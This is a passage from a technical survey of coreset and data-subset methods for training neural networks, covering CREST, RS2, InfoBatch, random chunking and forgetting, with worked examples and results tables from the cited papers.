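The bias mostly reflects the same staleness. If mini-batches are sampled uniformly from the subset, their average gradient equals the subset's weighted gradient up to scale, so the bias curve is not independent evidence of a second problem.

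Uneven weights are a separate cause, and they produce the variance. Suppose a coreset of 100 examples represents 1,000, with a weight of 1 on 99 of them and 901 on the last, and suppose all the gradients equal 1. The coreset's total weighted gradient matches the full data's total exactly, and its average weighted gradient is 10. A random mini-batch of ten has a 90 per cent chance of missing the heavy example, and its average is then 1. Otherwise its average is 91.

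Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually to 0.1 over the first tenth of training, and describe this as essential for the stability of CRAIG, GRAD-MATCH and GLISTER, but not of CREST or random mini-batches. This supports the idea that uneven weights are harmful, but they can't be the whole reason for the instability, because GLISTER doesn't weight its examples.

### Why persistent bias can prevent convergence

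SGD tolerates variance fairly well, because errors in different directions cancel over many steps and a smaller learning rate reduces what remains. But bias pushes the weights the same way at every step, so training settles where the coreset's gradient is zero, and the full gradient there is as large as the bias. In the one-weight model this point is w = 1, where the full gradient is 9. A smaller learning rate only makes training reach it more slowly.

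Yang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem with two cases. Its target is a point where the full gradient has length at most ν. In the favourable case, the bias is at most a fixed fraction of the full gradient's length, so it shrinks as training approaches the target. The number of steps needed is then roughly proportional to

(1/ν²) × (1 + σ²/(rν²))

where σ² is the variance of single-example gradients and r is the number of random examples that each mini-batch stands for.

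In the other case, the bias has a fixed bound ε that does not shrink with the gradient. The factor 1/ν² becomes 1/(ν² − ε), which is ten times larger when ν² = 0.01 and ε = 0.009. Once ε reaches ν², the theorem no longer guarantees convergence, though training may still converge.

Yang and colleagues measured the bias as a fraction of the full gradient on CIFAR-10. It stayed below 1 throughout training with CREST but could be large with CRAIG. Reselecting CRAIG's subset resets the error, but this may not be enough late in training, when the full gradient is small and even a modest absolute error can exceed it.

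### How CREST decides when to reselect

CREST predicts how the loss should change if the coreset still represents the data, and reselects when the actual loss departs from the prediction.

1. Draw several random subsets, each with 1 per cent of the data. For CIFAR-10 this is 500 images.
2. From each random subset, select a mini-batch of 128 images with CRAIG's greedy algorithm, so that their gradients represent the 500.
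3. Build a quadratic model of the loss from the gradient g_C and Hessian H_C of all these mini-batches together: F(δ) = L(w) + g_C·δ + ½δᵀH_Cδ. As in AdaCore, the Hessian estimate covers only the diagonal, and exponential averages smooth both the gradient and the curvature.
4. Train for T₁ steps, using one of the mini-batches at random for each step.
5. Measure the actual loss on a fresh random sample of the data and compute ρ = |F(δ) − actual loss| / actual loss.
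6. If ρ is at most a threshold τ, keep the mini-batches for another T₁ steps. Otherwise start again at step 1.

In the one-weight model, the predicted loss after the first step is 0.55 − 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.19, while the actual loss is 0.37. This gives ρ = 0.49, far above the threshold τ = 0.05 that Yang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The ratio ρ crosses 0.05 when w is about 0.07. At that point the coreset's gradient is −1.86 and the full gradient is −1.23. They have the same sign, but a 5 per cent error in the loss can accompany a 50 per cent error in the gradient.

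Selecting from random subsets reduces the variance of the gradient. The gradient of 500 random images is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, and its variance is about a quarter of that of the gradient of 128 random images. If 128 images selected from the 500 closely reproduce their gradient, the network can train on a gradient about as accurate as that of the 500 images with the computation of a 128-image mini-batch. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient variance of CREST's mini-batches was very close to that of the 500-image subsets. Each mini-batch represents only 500 images, so no image in it can represent thousands of others.

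The check compares losses directly but gradients only indirectly. Yang and colleagues derive a bound in which a small ρ implies a small gradient error, but the derivation treats |δᵀDδ| as equal to ‖Dδ‖·‖δ‖, where D is the difference between the two diagonal Hessians. This is true for one weight but not in general. If D has diagonal entries 1 and −1 and both weights move by 0.1, the errors in the loss cancel, but the gradient is still off by 0.14. A low ρ is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a coreset is still usable.

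The check also takes far longer than selection. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, selecting a mini-batch took 0.006 seconds on average and checking the threshold took 0.8. CREST therefore makes checks less frequent by increasing T₁ as the Hessian shrinks during training, and it prepares five mini-batches for each step in the interval.

### How long the subsets lasted

Yang and colleagues compared CREST with a version that selects a fresh mini-batch for every step. The number of reselections shows how long CREST could use the same selection:

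| | τ | Reselections, as a share of the every-step version (%) | Approximate steps per reselection | Accuracy kept (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.05 | 3 | 33 | 99 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 2 | 50 | 98 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.005 | 19 | 5 | 95 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 0.05 | 26 | 4 | 99 |

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and SNLI is a set of 570,000 sentence pairs, on which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa. They tuned τ and the frequency of checks separately for each dataset, so the intervals do not measure only how fast each subset stops matching the full data. Still, all of the intervals are far shorter than the hundreds of steps that correspond to R = 20 on CIFAR-10.

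The averages also don't show that CREST reselects often early in training and much less often later. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss, which changes rapidly at first and later becomes close to quadratic over a wide region. The learning rate must also contribute, because it drops by a factor of ten after 60 per cent of training and again after 85 per cent, so the same number of steps gives a smaller δ.

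An ablation study tested which parts of CREST mattered by removing them one at a time on CIFAR-10, with 10 per cent of the usual training steps. Relative error is the shortfall in accuracy compared with full training, in per cent.

| Version | Relative error (%) | Reselections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CREST | 4.33 | 185 |
| Linear instead of quadratic loss model | 7.45 | 343 |
| No smoothing of gradient and curvature | 7.44 | 369 |
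| Learnt examples not excluded | 4.61 | 346 |

Full training reached 92.1 per cent, so accuracy was about 88 per cent with the quadratic model and between 85 and 86 per cent with the linear one. The linear model led to more reselections because its Taylor expansion omits curvature. The quadratic model's prediction fails when the coreset's curvature differs from the full data's, which means the coreset is stale. The linear model's prediction also fails when the loss curves, even if the coreset still matches the full data perfectly, so many of its 343 reselections were probably unnecessary.

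The reason for the linear model's lower accuracy is less clear. Yang and colleagues attribute CREST's better final accuracy mainly to its slightly more frequent reselection in the first 1,000 steps. Frequent reselection later neither helped nor hurt. The version that kept learnt examples reselected almost exactly as often as the linear version but scored nearly 3 points higher. This supports part of their account, since it shows that the total number of reselections doesn't determine accuracy. But no run used CREST's schedule with the linear version, which would show whether the early reselections caused the difference.

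CRAIG reselected about as often as CREST in these experiments. It selected a new subset every epoch, and a budget of 10 per cent is about 7,800 steps, or 200 epochs on a 10 per cent subset. CREST's higher accuracy must therefore come from when it reselects or from its mini-batches, and comparisons with random selection suggest that the mini-batches matter a good deal. At the same budget, CREST's relative error was up to 18.2 points lower than that of the older coreset methods, but at most 2.3 points lower than that of random mini-batches. Random mini-batches therefore beat an older coreset method by almost 16 points on at least one dataset.

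With a 20 per cent budget, CREST beat random mini-batches by only 0.3 to 0.6 points on the three image datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that coresets help most when the budget is small.

### From a stale subset to a forgotten example

In the AdaCore paper, accuracy fell just after selection, when the subset should match the full data best, so staleness does not directly explain the drops. However, a new subset can very quickly stop matching the examples in the old one. Suppose the one-weight model has just been trained on its second example, so that w = 0.1. That example's gradient is now zero, and the first example's is −0.9. The first example alone matches the full gradient exactly, so gradient matching can discard the second without error. Training then moves w towards 1, and the second example's loss rises from 0 to 4.05. The model has forgotten the second example because of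 the term (H − H_C)δ, since that example had a second derivative of 10 even though its gradient was zero when it was discarded.

The same may happen in a network that has spent hundreds of steps on one subset. Because the learnt images have gradients close to zero, the next subset may contain only a few of them. As soon as the weights move, the gradients of these images grow again, but little in the new subset represents them. AdaCore's preconditioning would not obviously prevent this, because dividing a zero gradient by any curvature still gives zero. CREST's check would detect the problem once the random sample included enough of the forgotten images.

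Yang and colleagues measured forgetting among the images that CREST permanently excludes from training. CREST excludes an image if its measured losses stay below 0.1 throughout an interval of 20 steps. A loss below 0.1 means that the network gives the correct class a probability above 90 per cent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the excluded images was 92 per cent earlier in training, so the network had forgotten up to about 8 per cent of them. Accuracy later rose above 99 per cent, although the network never trained on these images again.

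So training on other images was enough to restore the lost accuracy. This is consistent with a temporary drop, in which accuracy recovers before the network trains on the old subset again. But the excluded images were easy, and networks forget easy images least, so accuracy on an ordinary subset might not recover as fully. Plotting gradient error and accuracy on the old subset at the same steps would test the connection directly, but Yang and colleagues did not do this.

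### Subsets that stay accurate for longer

Another approach is to choose a subset that is less likely to stop matching the full data. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling*, compare examples by their gradients at several sets of weights near the current one. Their method adds small random numbers to the weights, recomputes the gradients, and averages the distances between them over four such samples. It then selects examples greedily, as in CRAIG, from random subsets, as in CREST.

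In the one-weight model, the two examples have the same gradient at w = 0. At w = 0.1 their gradients are −0.9 and 0, and at w = −0.1 they are −1.1 and −2. The average distance between the gradients at these two points is 0.9, so the method can tell the examples apart without computing a second derivative.

A theorem by Chang and Khanna generalises this. If the subset's gradient differs from the full gradient by at most ε in mean square, over random weight changes of variance σ, then the sum of squared eigenvalues of H_C − H is at most of order ε/σ. In the one-weight model, the gradients differ by 9 times the change in w, so ε/σ = 81. This equals the squared difference between the second derivatives, which is consistent with the bound. In practice, Chang and Khanna perturb only the weights of the batch normalisation layers, which takes less computation and gave slightly better accuracy. The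 samples then provide no direct information about curvature in the directions of the other weights.

Their main tests involved label noise, meaning that some of the training labels were wrong. Mislabelled images have large gradients, so a method that matches gradients may give them too much influence. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| | Wrong labels (%) | Posterior sampling | CREST | Random |
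| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 0 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| SNLI | 50 | 60.6 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 50 | 36.4 | 35.7 | 28.6 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet-1k | 50 | 63.9 | 60.5 | 59.4 |

With correct labels, the three methods perform similarly, and CREST is slightly ahead on ImageNet-1k, a much larger collection of photographs. With half the labels wrong, posterior sampling beats the next best method on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 7.4 points. CREST's results vary widely under noise. With 60 per cent wrong labels, it reached only 33.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.2 for random selection and 67.0 for posterior sampling, but it beat random selection by almost 8 points on CIFAR-100. Part of the reason may be that CREST excludes images the network has learnt, so the remaining images are increasingly the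 mislabelled ones.

Wrong labels seem to degrade curvature estimates. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, Chang and Khanna got 58.7 per cent accuracy when they used the inverse Hessian to shape the random weight changes, compared with 73.2 per cent when the changes were of equal size in all directions.

The two papers also report different speeds for CREST. Yang and colleagues report that it was 1.7 to 2.5 times faster than full training. Chang and Khanna found that it sometimes took longer than full training. On ImageNet-1k, they found that it took 42 hours, compared with 20 for their own method, and used three times as much memory. Implementation and hardware could explain much of the difference between the papers.

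These results measure final accuracy and don't show that the subsets matched the full data for longer. Chang and Khanna reselect every epoch and do not vary the interval. They also compared the shape of the loss around the current weights on MNIST, using 1 per cent subsets. The improvement was small, with a mean squared difference from the full data's loss of 0.0662, against 0.0703 for CRAIG.

### Checking a subset without the full data

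CREST has to measure the loss on a sample from outside the coreset. *Efficient Representativeness-Aware Coreset Selection* (ERACS, NeurIPS 2025) uses only the gradients of the coreset's own examples. It monitors their signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average gradient with the spread around it, and selects a new coreset when the ratio falls.

Suppose three examples in a coreset have gradients of −1.2, −1 and −0.8. All three have the same sign, and the size of their average is about six times their standard deviation. After more training on the same three, the gradients might be −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The spread is the same but the average is zero, so the examples no longer share a direction for updating the network, and further steps mostly fit individual examples. *Efficient Representativeness-Aware Coreset Selection* interprets a fall in the ratio of average to standard deviation as a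 sign of overfitting to a stale subset, and reports gains of up to 5.4 per cent in test accuracy over earlier methods that reselect by gradient.

The ratio would also fall if the network were approaching a minimum of the full loss, where the average gradient is zero for any representative subset. A low ratio alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the coreset is stale or the network has nearly finished training. Mistaking a nearly trained network for a stale coreset may matter little if the extra reselections are as harmless as they were for CREST.

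Tang, Li and Chen (2026), in *GRACE*, extend adaptive reselection to large language models, for which scoring every example even once takes a lot of computation. They argue that reselecting at fixed intervals leads to unnecessary updates, so they periodically check whether gradient-related scores have changed by more than a threshold. If so, GRACE recomputes the scores of only some examples and propagates the changes to similar ones through a nearest-neighbour graph.

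## Random subsets redrawn every epoch

CREST and similar methods use computation to detect when a subset has gone stale. Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, instead draw a new random subset every epoch, without scoring or weighting any examples. On CIFAR-10 with S = 10 per cent, a network trained this way changed subset 199 times in 200 epochs and reached 91.7 per cent accuracy. Full training reached 95.5 per cent, and a network that kept one random subset throughout reached 78.4 per cent. Frequent changes of subset therefore do not by themselves cause a large loss of accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about subsets kept for 20 epochs, because a network trained on each subset for only one epoch has little chance to fit it closely.

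### Two ways of drawing a subset

The method, RS2 (repeated sampling of random subsets), has two versions. With replacement, it draws every subset from the whole dataset, including examples the network has already used. Without replacement, an example that has been in a subset cannot return until all the others have been used. At S = 10 per cent, ten subsets make up one pass through the data, after which the algorithm shuffles the dataset and starts again.

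Sampling without replacement is the same as ordinary training for fewer epochs. Two hundred epochs on 10 per cent subsets use the same mini-batches as 20 epochs on the full dataset, so switching subsets has no effect on the network. The gap between 91.7 and 95.5 per cent therefore comes entirely from taking a tenth as many steps.

The learning rate schedule needs to be compressed to fit the shorter run. Full training lowers the rate gradually over 200 epochs, so stopping after a tenth of the steps leaves it too high. Okanovic and colleagues got 83.9 per cent accuracy with the original schedule and 91.7 per cent with a compressed one. Sampling with replacement, also with a compressed schedule, gave 89.7 per cent.

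### Thirty methods on fixed subsets

Okanovic and colleagues compared RS2 with 22 ways of selecting real examples, including CRAIG, GRAD-MATCH and GLISTER, and with eight distillation methods, which create small sets of synthetic images. They did not include AdaCore or CREST. The selection experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ImageNet30, a subset of ImageNet. In the main comparison, each rival method chose one subset before training and kept it.

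| ImageNet, ResNet-18, test accuracy (%) | S = 1% | S = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RS2, best version | 47.0 | 66.0 |
| Best rival with a fixed subset | 18.1 | 55.1 |
| Fixed random subset | 8.9 | 52.1 |
| Full dataset | 69.5 | 69.5 |

The largest lead, 29 points, and the sevenfold reduction in running time both come from the 1 per cent subsets. Training on these took 40 minutes, but even the fastest rival method first needed about 250 minutes to train an auxiliary network for scoring the images. With 10 per cent subsets, training took 400 minutes, so the same overhead made the rival method only about 1.6 times slower.

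The fixed random subset baseline in the table uses the same selection rule and number of steps as RS2 but does not redraw the subset. Its accuracy is 14 points lower than RS2's at S = 10 per cent and 38 points lower at S = 1 per cent. Much of RS2's lead over the other methods may therefore come from using more distinct images.

RS2 did worse than a fixed random subset at S = 0.1 per cent, where an ImageNet subset has about one image per class. It reached 0.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.8 per cent for the fixed subset and 1.3 per cent for the best competing method. None of these networks is accurate enough to be useful, but Okanovic and colleagues suggest that RS2 did poorly because subsets this small vary too much from one draw to the next.

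### When the rivals also reselect

To make the comparison fairer, Okanovic and colleagues also changed the other methods' subsets every epoch. In some tests, they computed each method's scores once, treated them as probabilities, and drew a new subset from them every epoch. In others, they recomputed the scores with the current network and took the highest-ranked examples. They ran most of these tests only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet30, they redrew the subsets of only one other method, which reached 66.1 and 89.1 per cent at S = 10 per cent, compared with 73.0 and 92.0 per cent for RS2 without replacement.

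| Test accuracy (%) | S | Fixed subset | Redrawn at random from scores | Scores recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRAIG | 10% | 60.2 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| GLISTER | 10% | 75.7 | – | 81.4 |
| GraNd | 10% | 75.4 | 90.1 | 24.1 |
| CRAIG | 30% | 88.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| GLISTER | 30% | 90.1 | – | 86.6 |
| GraNd | 30% | 92.4 | 94.5 | 75.2 |

RS2 without replacement scored 91.7 per cent at S = 10 per cent and 94.3 per cent at S = 30 per cent. Its lead at 10 per cent depends on sampling without replacement, because RS2 with replacement scored 89.7 per cent, no better than random draws based on scores from CRAIG or from GraNd, which favours images with the largest gradients. Using the CRAIG or GraNd scores made little difference once the subsets were random and changed every epoch.

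Recomputing the scores helped eight of eleven methods at S = 10 per cent, but at S = 30 per cent ten of the eleven did worse than with a fixed subset. One possible reason is that a network stops training on images it has learnt, forgets some of them, and has to relearn them. This would affect GraNd most, because learnt images have small gradients. Okanovic and colleagues did not test this explanation. CRAIG with recomputed scores and RS2 both changed their subsets every epoch, so the 11-point difference between them at S = 10 per cent must come from which examples they chose.

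These results may depend on the implementation. GLISTER reached 91.9 per cent at S = 10 per cent in Killamsetty and colleagues' longer runs, which reselected the subset only every 20 epochs. The difference in computing time is more certain. Recomputing CRAIG's subsets took about 27,500 seconds, six times as long as training on all the data, while all of RS2's draws took about 0.1 seconds in total.

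### How long an example waits

With replacement, an example's chance of being in any given subset is p = S/100. At S = 10 per cent, the expected wait from one appearance to the next is

Σ k·p·(1 − p)^(k−1) = 1/p = 10 epochs

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. There is no maximum. The chance of waiting more than 20 epochs is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, and the chance of waiting more than 50 is about 0.5 per cent.

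Without replacement, every example appears once in each block of ten epochs. If an example is in subset i of one block and subset j of the next, its two appearances are 10 + j − i epochs apart. The average gap is again 10 epochs, but the maximum is 19, for an example in the first subset of one block and the last of the next.

A 10 per cent subset of CIFAR-10 takes about 39 steps per epoch, so the average wait of 10 epochs between selections of the same example is about 390 steps, the same as in ordinary training. The average wait in steps is the same for any subset size, because at S = 1 per cent, for example, the wait is 100 epochs but each epoch has a tenth as many steps. Replacing the subset less often lengthens the wait. If a random subset is replaced every R epochs, the expected time from one selection to the next is 100R/S epochs. At R = 20 and S = 10 per cent, this is 200 epochs, the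 length of a whole run.

A network trained with RS2 should also forget little because the gradient of a random subset, averaged over all possible draws, equals the full gradient. A single draw will be slightly off, but the typical error for 5,000 images is only about 15 per cent of the error for a mini-batch of 128. The network also uses each image once before the subset changes, compared with 20 times in the experiment where accuracy fell under CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH.

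A convergence theorem in Okanovic and colleagues' paper leads to the same conclusion. The theorem assumes unbiased gradients with limited variance. Its bound on the size of the gradient depends on the number of mini-batch steps, regardless of how many subsets they are split into. With S = 10 per cent, ten times as many epochs give the same bound as full training.

Okanovic and colleagues measured selection time, training time and test accuracy, but not accuracy on the previous subset. They also did not compare accuracy just before and just after each change of subset, so a brief fall could have gone unnoticed. When subsets are sampled without replacement, any such fall would be part of the forgetting that occurs in all ordinary training.

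The RS2 experiments also tested only the two extremes, a new subset every epoch and one subset for the whole run. The drops reported by Pooladzandi and colleagues occurred in between, at R = 20. Their random baseline covered intervals of 5 to 20 epochs, but with very few steps per subset, while the random mini-batches in the CREST experiments changed at every step. A direct test would train on random 10 per cent subsets with R = 1, 5 and 20, keep the number of steps the same, and track accuracy on the subset just replaced. The RS2 results also cannot show what happens when old examples never return, as when a network trains on each chunk of a dataset only once.

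### Dropping easy examples and bringing them back

RS2 spends as much computation on images the network has learnt as on those it gets wrong. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *InfoBatch*, describe a way to train less on the easy ones without biasing the gradient. Before each epoch, InfoBatch compares every example's most recently recorded loss with the average. It keeps all examples at or above the average and drops each of the others with probability r, usually 0.5. It then multiplies the gradients of the easy examples that remain by 1/(1 − r), so the expected contribution of an easy example with gradient g is

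r × 0 + (1 − r) × g/(1 − r) = g

With a drop probability of r = 0.5, an easy example returns after two epochs on average, and its chance of missing five in a row is about 3 per cent. These short gaps limit forgetting. InfoBatch does not update the loss of a dropped example, so it can't detect that the network has forgotten one until the example returns. But the example soon returns by chance, and if its loss is now above average, InfoBatch keeps it in every epoch until the loss falls below average again.

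Over the last eighth of training, InfoBatch uses all the data. Qin and colleagues explain that the gradient is unbiased only on average over many draws, and an example dropped near the end may not get another turn. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, where full training reached 80.6 per cent:

| Version | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Random dropping of easy examples only | 79.9 |
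| With all data at the end | 80.0 |
| With rescaled gradients | 80.3 |
| With both | 80.6 |

Training on all the data in the last epochs added 0.1 to 0.3 points, about as much as accuracy varied between runs, so the network had probably not forgotten much that had to be restored. Choosing easy examples also made little difference. When Qin and colleagues dropped a third of all images at random, with rescaling and a return to the full data at the end, accuracy was 80.5 per cent. These cuts are much milder than those in RS2, since the network still trained on about two thirds of the data.

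Rescaling can increase the variance of the gradient. *Efficient Training of Spiking Neural Networks by Spike-aware Data Pruning* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this added variance slowed convergence in spiking networks, whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. The paper's method keeps each example with a probability roughly proportional to the size of its gradient, but sets a minimum probability. Without that minimum, an example with a 1 per cent chance of being kept would count 100 times when it appeared, much like a heavily weighted image in a CRAIG subset.

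In *Progressive Data Dropout*, M S, Hao and colleagues (2025) drop easy examples without rescaling. In one version, they leave an image out of the weight updates once the network gives its correct class a probability of at least 30 per cent. The network still processes every image in each epoch, so a forgotten image can return promptly. The last epoch uses the full dataset. Test accuracy jumped in the first full-data epoch. It declined if more full-data epochs followed, which M S and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The jump could mean that the network had partly forgotten the dropped images, but training on a more typical mix could also have caused it, and they do not report accuracy on the dropped images.

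M S and colleagues also tried dropping images at random, with subset sizes meant to match those of the difficulty-based version. Random dropping was more accurate in 17 of 18 comparisons, but it also trained on more images in total, which may explain part of its advantage.

In *Adaptive Data Dropout*, Gahir, Patel and Gowda (2026) adjust the subset size based on training accuracy. Their method draws a new random subset every epoch, using fewer examples while accuracy is improving. When accuracy stalls or falls, it may use more. Every example has the same chance of selection, so the method doesn't single out easy examples and needs no rescaling to keep the average gradient unbiased.

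One version of adaptive data dropout was less accurate than full training for three of four networks on CIFAR-10, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, but more accurate for four of five on ImageNet, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. On ImageNet it used between a fifth and two fifths as many examples for weight updates as full training did. The subset grew sharply several times during training, when improvement slowed or reversed, but Gahir and colleagues do not compare these runs with otherwise identical ones in which the subset stayed small. The runs also ended with an epoch on the full dataset, and the researchers give no results without it.

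## Random chunks trained on once and never revisited

RS2 replaces each random subset after one epoch. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, instead split datasets at random into chunks and trained a network on each chunk in turn for 50 or 100 epochs, never returning to an earlier one. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, test accuracy fell from about 73 per cent with all the data in one chunk to about 45 per cent with chunks of 1,000 images. The chunks were random and every image had equal weight, so a network can forget earlier subsets without gradient-only selection or heavily weighted examples.

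### How the chunks are made

In continual learning, successive tasks usually contain different classes, for example aeroplanes and ships first, then dogs and cats. This makes learning difficult both because the data distribution changes and because the network no longer has access to most of the earlier data. Lee and Storkey removed the change in distribution to measure the effect of losing access.

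1. Shuffle the images within each class, then line up the classes one after another.
2. Deal the images out like cards, the first to chunk 1, the second to chunk 2 and so on, starting again at chunk 1 after the last chunk.
3. Shuffle the images within each chunk, and shuffle the order of the chunks.
4. Train on the first chunk for 50 epochs, or 100 for Tiny ImageNet. Continue from the resulting weights on the next chunk.

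Lee and Storkey split the data so that each chunk has the same number of images from each class. A CIFAR-100 chunk of 1,000 images, for example, has ten per class. They also tried chunks without this balance and saw the same trend, so uneven classes do not explain the results.

The experiments used ResNet-18, trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 and mini-batches of 32. Fifty epochs on a chunk of 1,000 images take about 1,600 steps, and 50 such chunks take about as many steps as 50 epochs on the full dataset. Either way, the network trains on each image 50 times, and only the order differs. In subset reselection terms, a chunk of 5,000 CIFAR images corresponds to S = 10 per cent and R = 50, except that no image returns.

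*On Anytime Learning at Macroscale* (2021) describes a similar setting, in which large batches from one distribution arrive in sequence. It notes that repeated passes over each batch make the whole sequence of training examples unrepresentative, even though each batch is a fair sample.

### How much accuracy chunking costs

Lee and Storkey compared ten random chunks with ten tasks that each contained different classes, to estimate how much of the usual performance loss in continual learning comes from chunking alone. They used DER++, which stores some past images with the network's earlier outputs for them and trains on both.

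| Test accuracy (%) | All data at once | Ten random chunks | Ten tasks | Share of loss due to chunking (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 50 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.6 | 50.5 | 39.0 | 47 |

On CIFAR-100, chunking costs 10.4 points and the full sequence of tasks costs 20.7, which gives the share of one half.

That share depends heavily on how well the method handles new classes. The estimate of one half comes from DER++ with 2,000 stored CIFAR-100 images, a setup that already prevents much of the damage from changing classes. In another experiment in the same paper, DER++ could store only 100 images, and its accuracy on ten tasks was 16.3 per cent. If its accuracy on random chunks stayed near 63 per cent, chunking would account for less than a fifth of the loss.

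Pretraining also reduces the drop in accuracy from training on chunks. When Lee and Storkey started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 accuracy was only about 10 points lower with chunks of 100 images than with all the data at once. The difference was about 30 points on a dataset of aircraft models, which has less in common with ImageNet.

### What the network forgets

A network could do badly on chunked data because it never learns each chunk properly, or because it learns each chunk and then forgets it. Lee and Storkey ruled out the first explanation for 50 chunks by showing that the training loss levelled off on every chunk and that the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the chunk it was training on.

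They then measured accuracy on the 5th, 20th and 40th chunks each time the network finished training on a new chunk. Accuracy on an old chunk soon fell to the same level as accuracy on the test set. Test accuracy kept rising from one chunk to the next, apart from brief drops at the start of new chunks.

The test curve is a control that Toneva and colleagues' experiment with two halves of CIFAR-10 lacked. Accuracy fell on the old chunk but rose on images the network had never trained on, so the fall was forgetting rather than general disruption. Once the two curves meet, the network classifies images it trained on for 50 epochs no more accurately than new ones. It has lost what was specific to the chunk but kept part of what applies to images in general. With chunks of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the network ends up misclassifying more than half of a chunk it once classified perfectly.

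Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, examined which examples a network forgets. They trained it on one random half of a dataset until it classified every example in that half correctly, then on the other half, and recorded when it began to permanently misclassify each example from the first half. In one experiment, they gave 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels. The network forgot these images quickly, but never forgot a large share of the correctly labelled ones. In pairs of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image, it forgot the mislabelled image first about 94 per cent of the time.

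If an image in the first half has a wrong label, the second half has many similar images with correct labels, and training on them corrects the network's answer. The same images help the network to keep classifying typical, correctly labelled images from the first half. Examples from rare groups have few similar images in the second half, with either the same label or a different one, and Maini and colleagues found that the network forgot them slowly. When they trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the first images it forgot included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds.

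*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) used privacy attacks to measure the same kind of loss. It found that standard image, speech and language models became less vulnerable to attacks on examples that had not appeared recently in training.

### Is it overfitting?

Accuracy of 100 per cent on a chunk suggests overfitting, but Lee and Storkey leave the question open, because a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data. They note that forgetting occurs even on the first few chunks, when the network has ample capacity to fit the new images and retain the old ones, so spare capacity alone does not prevent forgetting.

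Lee and Storkey also varied the number of epochs per chunk. Their standard settings of 50 and 100 epochs gave the best final accuracy, or very close to it, at every chunk size. The network clearly memorises each chunk, but there is little sign that less training would have helped it classify new images.

### Forgetting may not explain the whole loss

Lee and Storkey attribute the lower accuracy to forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, tested whether a system that forgets nothing would match ordinary training. They split CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, into four random chunks and saved a copy of the network after training on each chunk. They combined the features computed by all four copies, so that nothing learnt was lost.

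They compared only the features by freezing each network and training a new final layer on the whole dataset, so these accuracies are not directly comparable with Lee and Storkey's.

| Accuracy with a new final layer (%) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network trained on each chunk in turn | 64.6 | 78.3 |
| Four saved copies combined | 70.4 | 80.6 |
| One network trained on all chunks so far | 74.3 | 82.8 |
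| All data from the start | 75.2 | 83.7 |

Combining the copies recovered a little over half of the gap on CIFAR-100 and about two fifths on ImageNet-100. Hess and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the lack of co-observation, meaning the network never trains on images from different chunks together. A network can fit a small chunk using patterns that work only there, and keeping four sets of such patterns does not produce the more general features that would fit all the chunks at once. The gap remained with 8 and 12 chunks.

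The split between the two causes is approximate. Combining several networks often improves accuracy even when none has forgotten anything, so the improvement from 64.6 to 70.4 may overstate the effect of forgetting. It may also understate it, because each later copy started from weights that had already lost some earlier learning. Hess and colleagues checked for this with copies trained to reproduce the previous network's outputs, which reduces forgetting during training. The combined accuracy was no better in the supervised experiments.

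Hess and colleagues also found a gap between combined copies and joint training in networks trained without labels, which suggests that training without labels does not remove the problem entirely. *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?* (2021), however, reports that such networks perform about as well after sequential training as after joint training when the distribution barely changes.

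### Why continual-learning methods did no better than SGD

Lee and Storkey tested six continual-learning methods on random chunks. Five of them store past examples, and the sixth, EWC, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. With room for 500 stored examples, the methods performed about as well as plain SGD, except that two replay methods, ER and ER-ACE, beat it when the chunks were very small. Lee and Storkey explain that storing 500 images effectively adds 500 images to every chunk, which matters when the chunk has 500 images or fewer.

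The methods probably have little effect on larger chunks because they mainly prevent a network from forgetting whole classes. When a new task has only new classes, a network quickly stops predicting the old ones, and even a few stored images per class can counteract this. Random chunks contain every class, so the network keeps training on all of them. It loses information about thousands of individual images instead, and 500 stored examples, or 1 per cent of CIFAR-100, can preserve very little of that.

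Larger memories do help. On ImageNet-100, Hess and colleagues improved accuracy from 78.3 to 79.4 per cent by storing 1,250 images from each chunk, and to 81.3 per cent by storing 12,500. Training the network to match its previous outputs, without storing any images, gave 79.9 per cent. Some continual-learning methods therefore help on random chunks, so Lee and Storkey's result does not generalise to all of them.

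### Averaging the weights from each chunk

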